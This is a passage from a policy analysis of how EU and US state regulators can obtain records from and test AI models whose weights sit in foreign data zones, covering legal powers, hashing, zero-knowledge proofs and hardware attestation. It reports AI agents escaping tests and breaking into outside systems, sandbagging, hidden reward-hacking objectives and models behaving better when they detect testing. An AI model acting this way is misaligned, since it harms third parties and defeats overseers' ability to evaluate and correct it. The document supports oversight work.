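The rules for general-purpose models therefore allow a larger single fine for not responding than competition law does, but they are weaker against a company that has decided to keep refusing. One possible defence of the lack of inspections is that the Office can learn more about what a model can do today by evaluating it than by searching the developer's records. But to find out what the developer knew last year, officials would look in its emails and test logs.

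### What the Office has done so far

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days earlier, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can also appoint independent experts, and will probably need them to examine several large models at once.

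The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies that received them. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients.

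The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In competition law, answering a "simple request" is voluntary, and the Commission can punish a company for a false answer but not for failing to reply. The Omnibus makes the same distinction for AI systems, but Article 91 does not. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for not complying. A provider that ignored one of the letters could still argue that the title made it think a reply was optional. The Office would avoid this argument by making its next request in a formal decision.

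The recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office wrote to them after their AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers during the summer. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office considered these insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One difficulty may be that the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agent had escaped from a test environment.

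Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By early December there was no public sign that it had taken any of these steps, demanded access to a model under Article 92 or opened proceedings for a fine. There was also no sign that a provider had cited a data zone's law as a reason to refuse.

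### A provider with its weights in the Gulf

Suppose an American developer with a yearly turnover of €30 billion sells access to a new model across the EU and keeps the weights, training logs and raw test results in a Gulf data zone. The model poses systemic risk, and the Office suspects it helps more with cyberattacks than the developer has reported.

The Office first gets the copy of the technical documentation from the developer's representative in Dublin. It learns from this how the developer trained the model, how much computing power it used, which cybersecurity tests it ran and what scores it recorded. The Office can check whether the tests were reasonable and whether the scores match the developer's public claims. But the copy contains no weights or code to run, none of the model's raw answers to the tests, and no log showing whether the developer ran a test five times and reported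 only the best result.

The Office therefore requests the logs and raw results under Article 91. The developer sends a longer report but says the host's law forbids it to export the rest. As in Nuctech, the Office should ask for proof that the law bans disclosure of these files and that the developer has sought permission. The interim order in that case suggests that, even with this proof, the ban would not normally excuse the developer.

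The Office then consults the AI Board, and the Commission adopts a decision under Article 92 that requires access through an API within, say, four weeks. The developer would find it very hard to refuse on the basis of the host's law, because European customers already query the model every day and receive answers from the zone. If that law permits this, it can hardly forbid the same exchange with a regulator.

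The Office could learn a good deal from the API, but API users only see the model with its safeguards on. To find out what the model would do without them, the Office also asks for a version with the safeguards removed, or for supervised access to the weights inside the zone. The developer refuses both. Its argument is stronger this time, because no customer gets such access and the host may have strict rules about who can touch the machines. The Office can answer that the developer's own engineers have this access, and that the implementing regulation allows the Commission to request as much access as they have.

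If the developer still refuses, the Commission can open proceedings for a fine. The maximum is 3% of €30 billion, or €900 million, which is about 11 days of the developer's sales. The actual fine could be much lower, because the Commission must consider how serious the refusal was and how long it lasted.

Under competition law, the same company could be fined at most €300 million for refusing information, but a daily penalty of 5% of average daily turnover would add €4.1 million a day. The combined total would pass €900 million after 146 days and keep growing. Under the AI Act, a developer that has paid its fine faces little further penalty from that decision.

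The developer does have to fear losing the European market. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU, it would earn €6 billion a year there, and a withdrawal would cost it €900 million in less than eight weeks. Article 93 is therefore a stronger threat than Article 101. It is also harder to use, because European hospitals, banks and software companies may have built products on the model and would be harmed too. A restriction on new customers, or on the features most useful for cyberattacks, would be easier to defend in court than a full withdrawal.

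The developer might ignore the Commission. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, national courts in the member states enforce the Commission's fines, so the Commission could pursue the developer's bank accounts and other property in Europe. Courts in the Gulf have no duty to help. To keep the developer's chatbot from European users, the Office might use its powers over AI systems. These include a power from EU product-safety law to require internet companies to restrict access to a website if nothing else can stop a serious risk.

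None of these penalties gives the Office the training logs. The Act has no rule like the one in the Foreign Subsidies Regulation that lets the Commission decide a case on the available facts. The closest equivalent applies to providers that follow neither the code of practice nor a European standard, which must show by other means that they comply. If such a provider withholds its raw test results, the Commission can say that it has not shown compliance. A provider that has signed the code may be in a better position, but signing commits it to careful testing and would not protect it if the Office found the testing poor.

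### If another company runs the zone

If a developer rents servers from an independent Gulf cloud company, the Office cannot order that company to produce its records of what the developer did, or fine it for refusing. Articles 91 and 92 apply only to the provider of the model "concerned" and its representative. The Act's term "operator" covers providers, importers, professional users and similar roles, but not a business that runs a data centre. Under competition law or the Digital Services Act, the Commission could at least have sent the cloud company a request.

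Some cloud companies, such as Amazon and Google, also develop their own models. The Office can investigate them as providers of those models, but that gives it no right to a customer's files. That would change if the Gulf company had paid the developer to make the model and sold it in the EU under its own name, because the Gulf company would then be a provider itself.

The Office has to work through the developer. It can demand the hosting contract, the bills and any usage reports from the cloud company. It can also tell the developer to use its rights as a customer, for example to ask the cloud company for a copy of the access logs or instruct it to admit the Office's experts to the system. The duty to keep access free of "other constraints" supports such a demand. If the cloud company refuses, the developer should be able to show letters proving that it tried. Without them, the Commission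 could treat the refusal as the developer's own.

This arrangement helps the Office because an independent cloud company has less reason than the developer to falsify records. If the developer's account of how many chips a training run used doesn't match the cloud company's bills, the Office will know what to ask about next.

### If a state owns the provider

The Act's definition of a provider includes a "public authority, agency or other body", so a government that sells a model in the EU has the same duties as a private company. A state-owned company clearly does too. State immunity would probably not exempt them, because it usually doesn't cover commercial acts such as selling access to a model.

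Whether the Commission could collect a fine would depend on who the provider was. Article 299 makes the Commission's fines enforceable against "persons other than States". That includes a state-owned company with its own legal identity, and the Commission could pursue the company's European bank accounts. If the provider were a ministry, Article 299 would probably not help, and the Commission would have to rely mainly on restricting sales.

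The government that owns the developer might also host the zone. The developer could then cite a ban on disclosure that its own shareholder had imposed, possibly after the inquiry began, as China did for Nuctech. But this government could also end the conflict by permitting disclosure. If the developer says it asked its owner for permission and was refused, the Office can reasonably treat the refusal as a business decision.

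The developer's strongest objection would be about military use. The Act does not cover AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. If the army of the state that owns the developer uses a special version of the model, the Office cannot demand that version or its logs. The version sold in Europe is still covered, even if both began with the same weights. The developer would have to separate the two sets of records, preferably before it starts selling in Europe, because the Office is unlikely to accept that a civilian product's test results are a military secret.

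## Record, reporting and audit duties in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require them to pay for an outside audit. Because developers must provide the information to the state themselves, officials seldom need to retrieve anything from a data centre. Storing files in a foreign data zone does not end this duty. Unlike the EU AI Act, however, none of the three laws lets officials test a model.

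California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), has applied since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 6 July 2026, Illinois enacted the first American law to require independent audits of these developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

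### Who the laws cover

The laws share most of their definitions. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a company cannot avoid the revenue test by having a small subsidiary in a data zone train the model. Smaller developers have a few of the same duties, but the attorneys general can seek fines under these laws only from large developers.

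A capable model trained with less computing power than the laws' threshold falls outside them, however rich its developer. Developers calculate the computing power themselves, and if a developer trained its model in a data zone, the logs and bills needed to check the figure may be there too. California seems to have anticipated this problem, because from 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year and consider whether outsiders can verify which companies and models they cover.

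The New York and Illinois definitions of a "person" cover corporations, but the only other bodies they cover are nongovernmental. Both laws would therefore probably apply to a state-owned company that trained its own model, but not to a foreign ministry that did so.

### What developers publish and report

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects unreleased model weights from theft. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

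Companies can choose their own methods and standards but must then keep to what they promised (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A developer that promises little can therefore comply more easily than one that promises a lot. The law does not require a developer to commit to keeping copies of all test results in California, but if its framework included that commitment, the state could fine it for leaving the only copies in Riyadh.

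A large developer that releases a new model must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring can also count if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

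| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office within the state's financial regulator | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred |
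| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

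### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use a new model internally for months before selling it, and while it stays inside the company, no customers can notice a problem. California therefore requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The framework must also cover the risk that a model will get around the company's own oversight, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) links to growing concern about AI systems evading safety controls. New York and Illinois have copied both rules.

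The public cannot see these summaries. An earlier version of the California bill would have made developers publish their internal-use assessments, but late amendments replaced that requirement with confidential summaries, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

Developers must summarise "any" assessment, so a developer that made none would have nothing to send. The state would then have to argue that the developer had broken its own framework, which must describe how it assesses internal risks.

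In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). The AI Office has asked about the break-in. If a similar break-in killed or injured no one and caused less than $1 billion in damage, California's 15-day reporting rule would probably apply only if the agents had deceived their developer to defeat its controls. The law exempts tests designed to provoke such deception, but a test of hacking skills is not obviously one of those. A company and an official could reasonably disagree about whether the law's definitions required the company to report the break-in.

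New York's law may not cover some internal models held in data zones. An amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) limits the law to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A model that the company sells to New Yorkers is covered wherever its weights are. A model trained in the Gulf and used only by the company's staff there is probably not covered, though it might be if even one team of engineers in Manhattan worked on it. California's law has no such clause, but the US Constitution limits how far a state can regulate conduct outside its borders.

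### What officials can demand beyond the reports

None of the laws gives officials a specific power to demand training logs, raw test results or weights, and none requires a developer to keep them. A developer may redact parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The main retention rule requires it to keep the unredacted version for five years. Complying with foreign law is not a listed reason for redacting, so a host state's ban on disclosure would not by itself justify one.

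New York originally planned to require more. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes the version Hochul first signed, which let officials request a developer's unredacted safety protocol and required the developer to keep detailed test records. The 2026 amendment replaced that text with one much closer to California's. This was a loss for regulators worried about data zones, because a duty to keep test records applies wherever the records are, and a company under that duty cannot excuse missing records by saying it deleted them in the ordinary course of business.

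DIGIT can make rules that restore some of what the legislature repealed. The amended law allows it to consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. It could, for example, require developers to send a fuller account of the tests they ran, though a developer might challenge a rule that went as far as the repealed text.

The attorneys general also have investigative powers under older laws, such as those against business fraud, and can demand documents in court once they sue. An American court would probably order a developer to produce its own records held abroad. A subpoena is therefore the states' most promising way to get raw test results from a data zone, but officials need grounds for suspicion before they issue one.

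### What auditors in Illinois can see

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has followed the rules on frameworks, public reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. If the developer published a test score, the auditor would have good grounds to ask for the results behind it.

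The auditor might also need to know about the data zone itself. The framework has to cover the security of unreleased weights, so an auditor could ask the same questions about entry and encryption keys as the AI Office, and check whether the developer has followed its own security plan. The auditor is a private party invited by the developer and uses no state power, so the rule against enforcing a state's law on foreign soil does not bar a visit. Inviolability does not bar one either if whoever controls the premises agrees to it.

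The developer may forbid the auditor from copying documents or taking notes, and may require the auditor to read them on its premises. The law does not specify which premises, so a developer could offer a reading room in Chicago or require travel to Riyadh. If the host country refused the auditor a visa, the developer would still have to provide access to the materials somewhere else.

The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the audit as a move from transparency to verification. That description fits the developer's conduct much better than its model, because the auditor checks whether the developer did what it promised but does not have to find out independently what the model can do. "Materials" might cover access to the model if the auditor could not check a promise without it, but the law does not mention testing. The audit also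 does not cover the separate section on incident reports, so an auditor could approve a developer that had concealed an incident, unless the concealment also violated the framework.

State officials see less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. Officials can request access to the report, but the redactions still apply. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it offers a frontier model, plus five years. If the state obtains unredacted reports or auditors' working papers, they are exempt from public-records requests, so the legislature apparently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps by subpoena.

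Developers choose and pay their auditors, which gives an auditor who wants to be rehired a reason to be lenient. The law tries to limit this by banning financial interests between developer and auditor, and payments that depend on the result. The auditor must also describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed. Officials should be suspicious of a report based only on summaries and interviews, without logs from the zone.

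### A developer with its files in a data zone

Suppose a San Francisco company keeps its weights, training logs and raw test results in a Saudi virtual hub, and Saudi Arabia has adopted its draft law. The Saudi authorities would normally have to leave the files alone. This would have little effect on California's oversight, because the state only requires reports that the company's own staff write. If the United States were the designated state, Saudi Arabia might even have to help enforce a California court's final orders, though the published accounts of the draft do not discuss state courts.

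The hub's protection covers the files stored there, but not the framework on the company's website or the summaries it has sent to California officials. The company could keep the unredacted versions in the hub, because California law does not specify where they must be kept.

The company also controls the files, and it needs the test results to write the report and run its business, so it cannot easily claim that the zone prevents it from reporting. Without those results, it would have trouble following its own framework.

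The laws are weakest when a company refuses to comply. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue earns enough to cover a $1 million fine in less than an hour. A state might count each false statement as a separate violation, but even 20 such fines would total less than a day's revenue. The California bill originally allowed fines of up to $10 million, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate in the state without registering, but the penalty is only $1,000 a day. None of the laws expressly empowers officials to take a model off the market.

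### Finding a false or missing report

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone is not enough. This criticism applies especially to data zones, where officials cannot easily inspect the original records.

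State regulators can compare documents that should agree. A developer sends similar reports to several states, and Narayan proposes that states share the confidential ones through a platform that financial regulators already use. Illinois requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make differences between models or companies easier to spot. Each state also accepts incident reports from the public, so the victim of a break-in by AI agents could report it even if the developer did not. But outsiders might find no trace of a failure that stayed inside the company.

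All three states excuse a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Internal emails and raw test results would usually be the best evidence of this, so an attorney general would still need a subpoena to get them.

Regulators also need staff to check reports. New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and was still hiring for it (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍*). The Act gives the centre no right of access to companies'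 models, so it will have to test public versions or rely on companies to cooperate.

### What whistleblowers add

An employee may know that a test result is missing when no document outside the company would show it. California forbids developers to punish certain employees for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Developers also can't use contracts to prevent these reports. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Courts can block retaliation while a case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins. Illinois has similar prohibitions but not these court procedures.

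These rules protect employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher who ran the missing test would qualify, but an accountant who noticed an unexplained computing bill probably would not. Late changes to the California bill removed protection for contractors, so technicians who work for an independent data-centre operator are not covered by it. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees who report violations.

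MultiState, which tracks state legislation, notes in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* that the act's final text omits whistleblower protection. New York's general labour law partly fills this gap. Since 2022, it has protected workers who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct. Because it covers former employees and many independent contractors, it reaches more people than California's AI rules.

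A whistleblower can help regulators without taking files out of a data zone. If a researcher tells the attorney general that the company ran a particular biological-weapons test on 3 March and left the result out of its report, the state can demand that specific result, and American courts favour such precise requests. The state can also question the people who ran the test, even if the records are stored in Riyadh.

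Large developers in California and Illinois must also give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the complaints with directors and officers at least every quarter. A serious complaint should therefore create written records at head office, which an attorney general could subpoena even if the test results were in the foreign data zone.

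Whistleblower protection is least certain for staff who work in the zone. California could try to punish a San Francisco company for dismissing an engineer in Riyadh who reported a problem, but its employment laws do not normally apply to work done abroad. It also could not stop the host country from prosecuting the engineer for disclosing secrets. A colleague in California with access to the same files could report the problem with much less risk.

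## Testing a model whose weights stay in the zone

A regulator can test a model while its weights stay in the zone, by sending questions, training examples or its own staff to the machines that run it. The American state laws give officials no right to do this, but Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office request such access. How much the Office would learn depends on how deep its access goes and whether the developer has connected it to the right model.

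### What each level of access can answer

Suppose again that the Office suspects a developer of under-reporting its model's hacking ability. For each level of access, the table gives one question that the Office could settle and one that it could not.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public service | Will the service write attack code for a customer who asks? | Could the model write the code with the filters off? |
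| Queries with safeguards removed | How often does the model break into a test network? | Did the model do worse than it could? |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | What could a thief who retrained the model get it to do? | Did the developer know this before the release? |
| Internal activations | Does the model process the question as a test? | What in its training caused that? |
| Full weights and training records | Which results did the developer leave out of its report? | How will the model behave in a situation nobody has tried? |

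Public queries are the weakest evidence of a model's ability because separate software often filters the questions and answers, so a refusal may come from the filter rather than the model.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and that the testers had deliberately left it connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. A regulator might have missed this behaviour if it had tested only a filtered service. The incident also gives a host state a fair reason to insist that such tests in its territory run offline. The Institute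 itself no longer allows internet access by default.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at the same institute trained five models, some of which hid their abilities, and asked a second team to identify those models. The team could not reliably do so by asking questions, because a model that convincingly imitates a weaker one gives the same answers. Further training worked much better, and a single correct worked example was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

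A regulator can have a model fine-tuned without the weights leaving the zone. It can send its examples to the developer's machines, which train a copy of the model there, and then query that copy.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between receiving a question and answering it. They can help an evaluator check whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to represent being tested, it misbehaved more often in some tests. An evaluator who could read only its answers would have seen the better behaviour. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret many such patterns, so a regulator would be wise to treat them as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

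*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), offers the clearest comparison between levels of access. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which had only a customer's access to the model, did not. Four teams are a small sample, and the researchers had planted the flaw themselves, but whether a model has a hidden objective is the sort of question an AI regulator would most want to answer.

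Training and test records can also reveal what earlier versions of a model did. By July 2026, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed some transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff noticed them in August while assembling files for METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and found a fourth incident. It had occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so no test of a current model would have revealed it. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

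### Whether the regulator is testing the right model

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a website where users vote between models' answers. It ranked second. The version Meta released for download ranked 32nd when the site added it. A developer that keeps its weights in a data zone could likewise connect a regulator to a safer model than the one it sells, and the regulator could not enter the zone to check.

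A regulator can use a cryptographic hash to check whether a model's weights have changed since release. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one number in the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The developer would compute the hash of its weights when it released the model and send it to the regulator. If a dispute arose a year later, someone in the zone would run the same program on the stored weights, and a different hash would show that the file had changed.

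Hashing takes little compute and a hash is useless to a thief, but the regulator has to trust the operator to hash the right file both times. The operator could keep the registered file on a disk for inspection and use a different file to serve customers. The developer would also have to register a new hash with every update.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof can show that registered weights produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve. The developer first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and ties the developer to one set of weights. It then supplies a proof with each answer, which anyone with the commitment can check.

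*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the time and storage needed for Llama 4 Maverick. Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One advanced chip can then prove about 110 tokens, or word fragments, a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify. At those speeds, a regulator's test of 10,000 such requests would take one chip about 26 hours to prove and one checking computer about 47 hours to verify.

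Proving every answer is practical for an official test but not for a whole commercial service, because proving an answer takes at least 72 times as much computing as producing it. A regulator could instead pose as an ordinary customer and later demand proofs for a random sample of the answers it received. Proving one request in a thousand would add about 7% to the developer's computing, provided it serves the model in a form that the proof system can handle. The developer would not know in advance which answers it would have to prove, so it would risk being caught if it used one model for the test and another for the public service.

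FlashProve requires much less trust in the operator than a hash alone does. The developer must still commit to the right weights, and the proof does not show how the developer trained them or what filters surround them. The software is also new, and Pogorelec reports that its makers do not promise that their paper, formally checked protocol and running code all match.

Other methods need less computation but suit a data zone less well. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes a fingerprint of a model's activations as it answers, which can reveal that someone has altered the model. The fingerprint takes up only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, but checking it requires running the same model, so the regulator would need its own copy of the weights or a trusted person in the zone who had one. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and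 colleagues, 2026) proposes using techniques designed for private computing to verify answers with less computation than zero-knowledge proofs require.

### Trusting the chip

Hardware attestation is a signed statement by a chip about what it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software it loads, and that software can be set up to hash the model's weights as well. The chip signs the result with the key. The regulator checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* explains that attestation shows the calculation took place in an environment the chip had measured, but does not prove the calculation itself.

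Companies already use it commercially. In Google's Private AI Compute, a service for handling users' private data, machines get the credentials they need to work only after passing such a check, according to a November 2025 Google document cited by noze. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published their own design in June 2025. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's Hopper chips, Zhu and colleagues found that the protected mode slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%.

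The regulator has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has tampered with the machine. The second assumption is the weaker one in a data zone. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, using a device they built for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from current Intel server chips, which would let an attacker forge the signed statements, and showed that the attack could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. On AMD's chips, they instead extracted the signing keys of a program running inside a protected virtual machine. The attack needs physical access, which the operator of a data centre always has. Where the host has promised not to enter the premises, its inspectors cannot look for such a device.

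### A joint test on secured machines

The developer does not want the regulator to copy its weights, and the regulator does not want the developer to see the test questions in advance and train the model to answer them well. A secured machine can keep both the weights and the questions secret. Each side first inspects the software that will run the test. The developer then loads its encrypted weights, and the regulator loads its encrypted questions. The machine decrypts them only after its chip has attested that it is running the agreed software. After the test, the machine releases the scores and erases everything else.

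Schnabl and colleagues (2025) built a working version in *Attestable Audits*, using the openly available Llama 3.1 and standard test questions. A frontier model would need many linked chips, which are harder to secure than one machine. The design also works best for tests with fixed questions and automatic marking. An evaluator who gets a strange answer usually wants to follow up, and the two sides would have to agree beforehand how much of the conversation the evaluator could see.

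The regulator could depend less on the operator by buying the machines itself, sealing them and keeping an inspector beside them during the test. The inspector would need an invitation from whoever controls the premises. The seals would make an attack like TEE.fail much harder to hide.

The regulator would still need to confirm that the developer had loaded the model it sells. It could compare the hash of the loaded weights with the one the developer registered, then put the same ordinary questions to the secured machine and the public service and compare the answers statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this kind of comparison to companies that sell access to Meta's openly available models, and found that 11 of 31 services gave answers detectably different from those of the original weights. A difference does not prove fraud, because a company may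 have compressed the model to save money, but the regulator would know what to ask about.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026 are the best recent example of access by consent. Anthropic let METR see more than outsiders usually do and did not use a foreign law to withhold anything, but it still decided what METR could see and publish.

For their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. In particular, examples that Anthropic had left out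 of the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In November METR published a much larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the benchmark scores included those of unreleased models, though METR neither requested nor received access to try these models. METR was therefore studying the company's records and had to accept the scores as Anthropic had recorded them.

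METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence includes scores on a combined benchmark, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before, although other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Under the terms of the study, METR could tell readers when a conclusion depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up is especially hard for outsiders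 to assess because, according to Brinsa, some of the evidence for weighing rival explanations is secret. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report show how redaction can affect a conclusion. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. A reader of the public version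 would have had much less reason to suspect this.

METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

A regulator with legal powers would be better placed than METR's readers, because it could see the unredacted evidence and keep it confidential. It should worry more about the requests a company declines. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, but a developer that declined the AI Office's requests would risk a fine.

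### Theft of weights and control over what the regulator sees

Developers object that every new person and machine with access to the weights gives thieves another target. Evaluators do get attacked. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public computer systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A thief can use such a key to run up a bill, but the theft of a copy of the weights would be much worse because no regulator could take it back.

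The risk of theft is a strong argument against sending a copy of the weights to Brussels, but a much weaker one against other kinds of access. Queries reveal very little of the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used the public API to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, but not the rest of either model. Fine-tuning and joint tests can run on the developer's own premises, and the developer can limit how much data leaves them each day. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte at one byte each, so a thief limited to one gigabyte a day would need almost three years to get them out. Ordinary test answers would easily fit within that limit. FlashProve's proofs would not, so the regulator would have to check them inside the zone.

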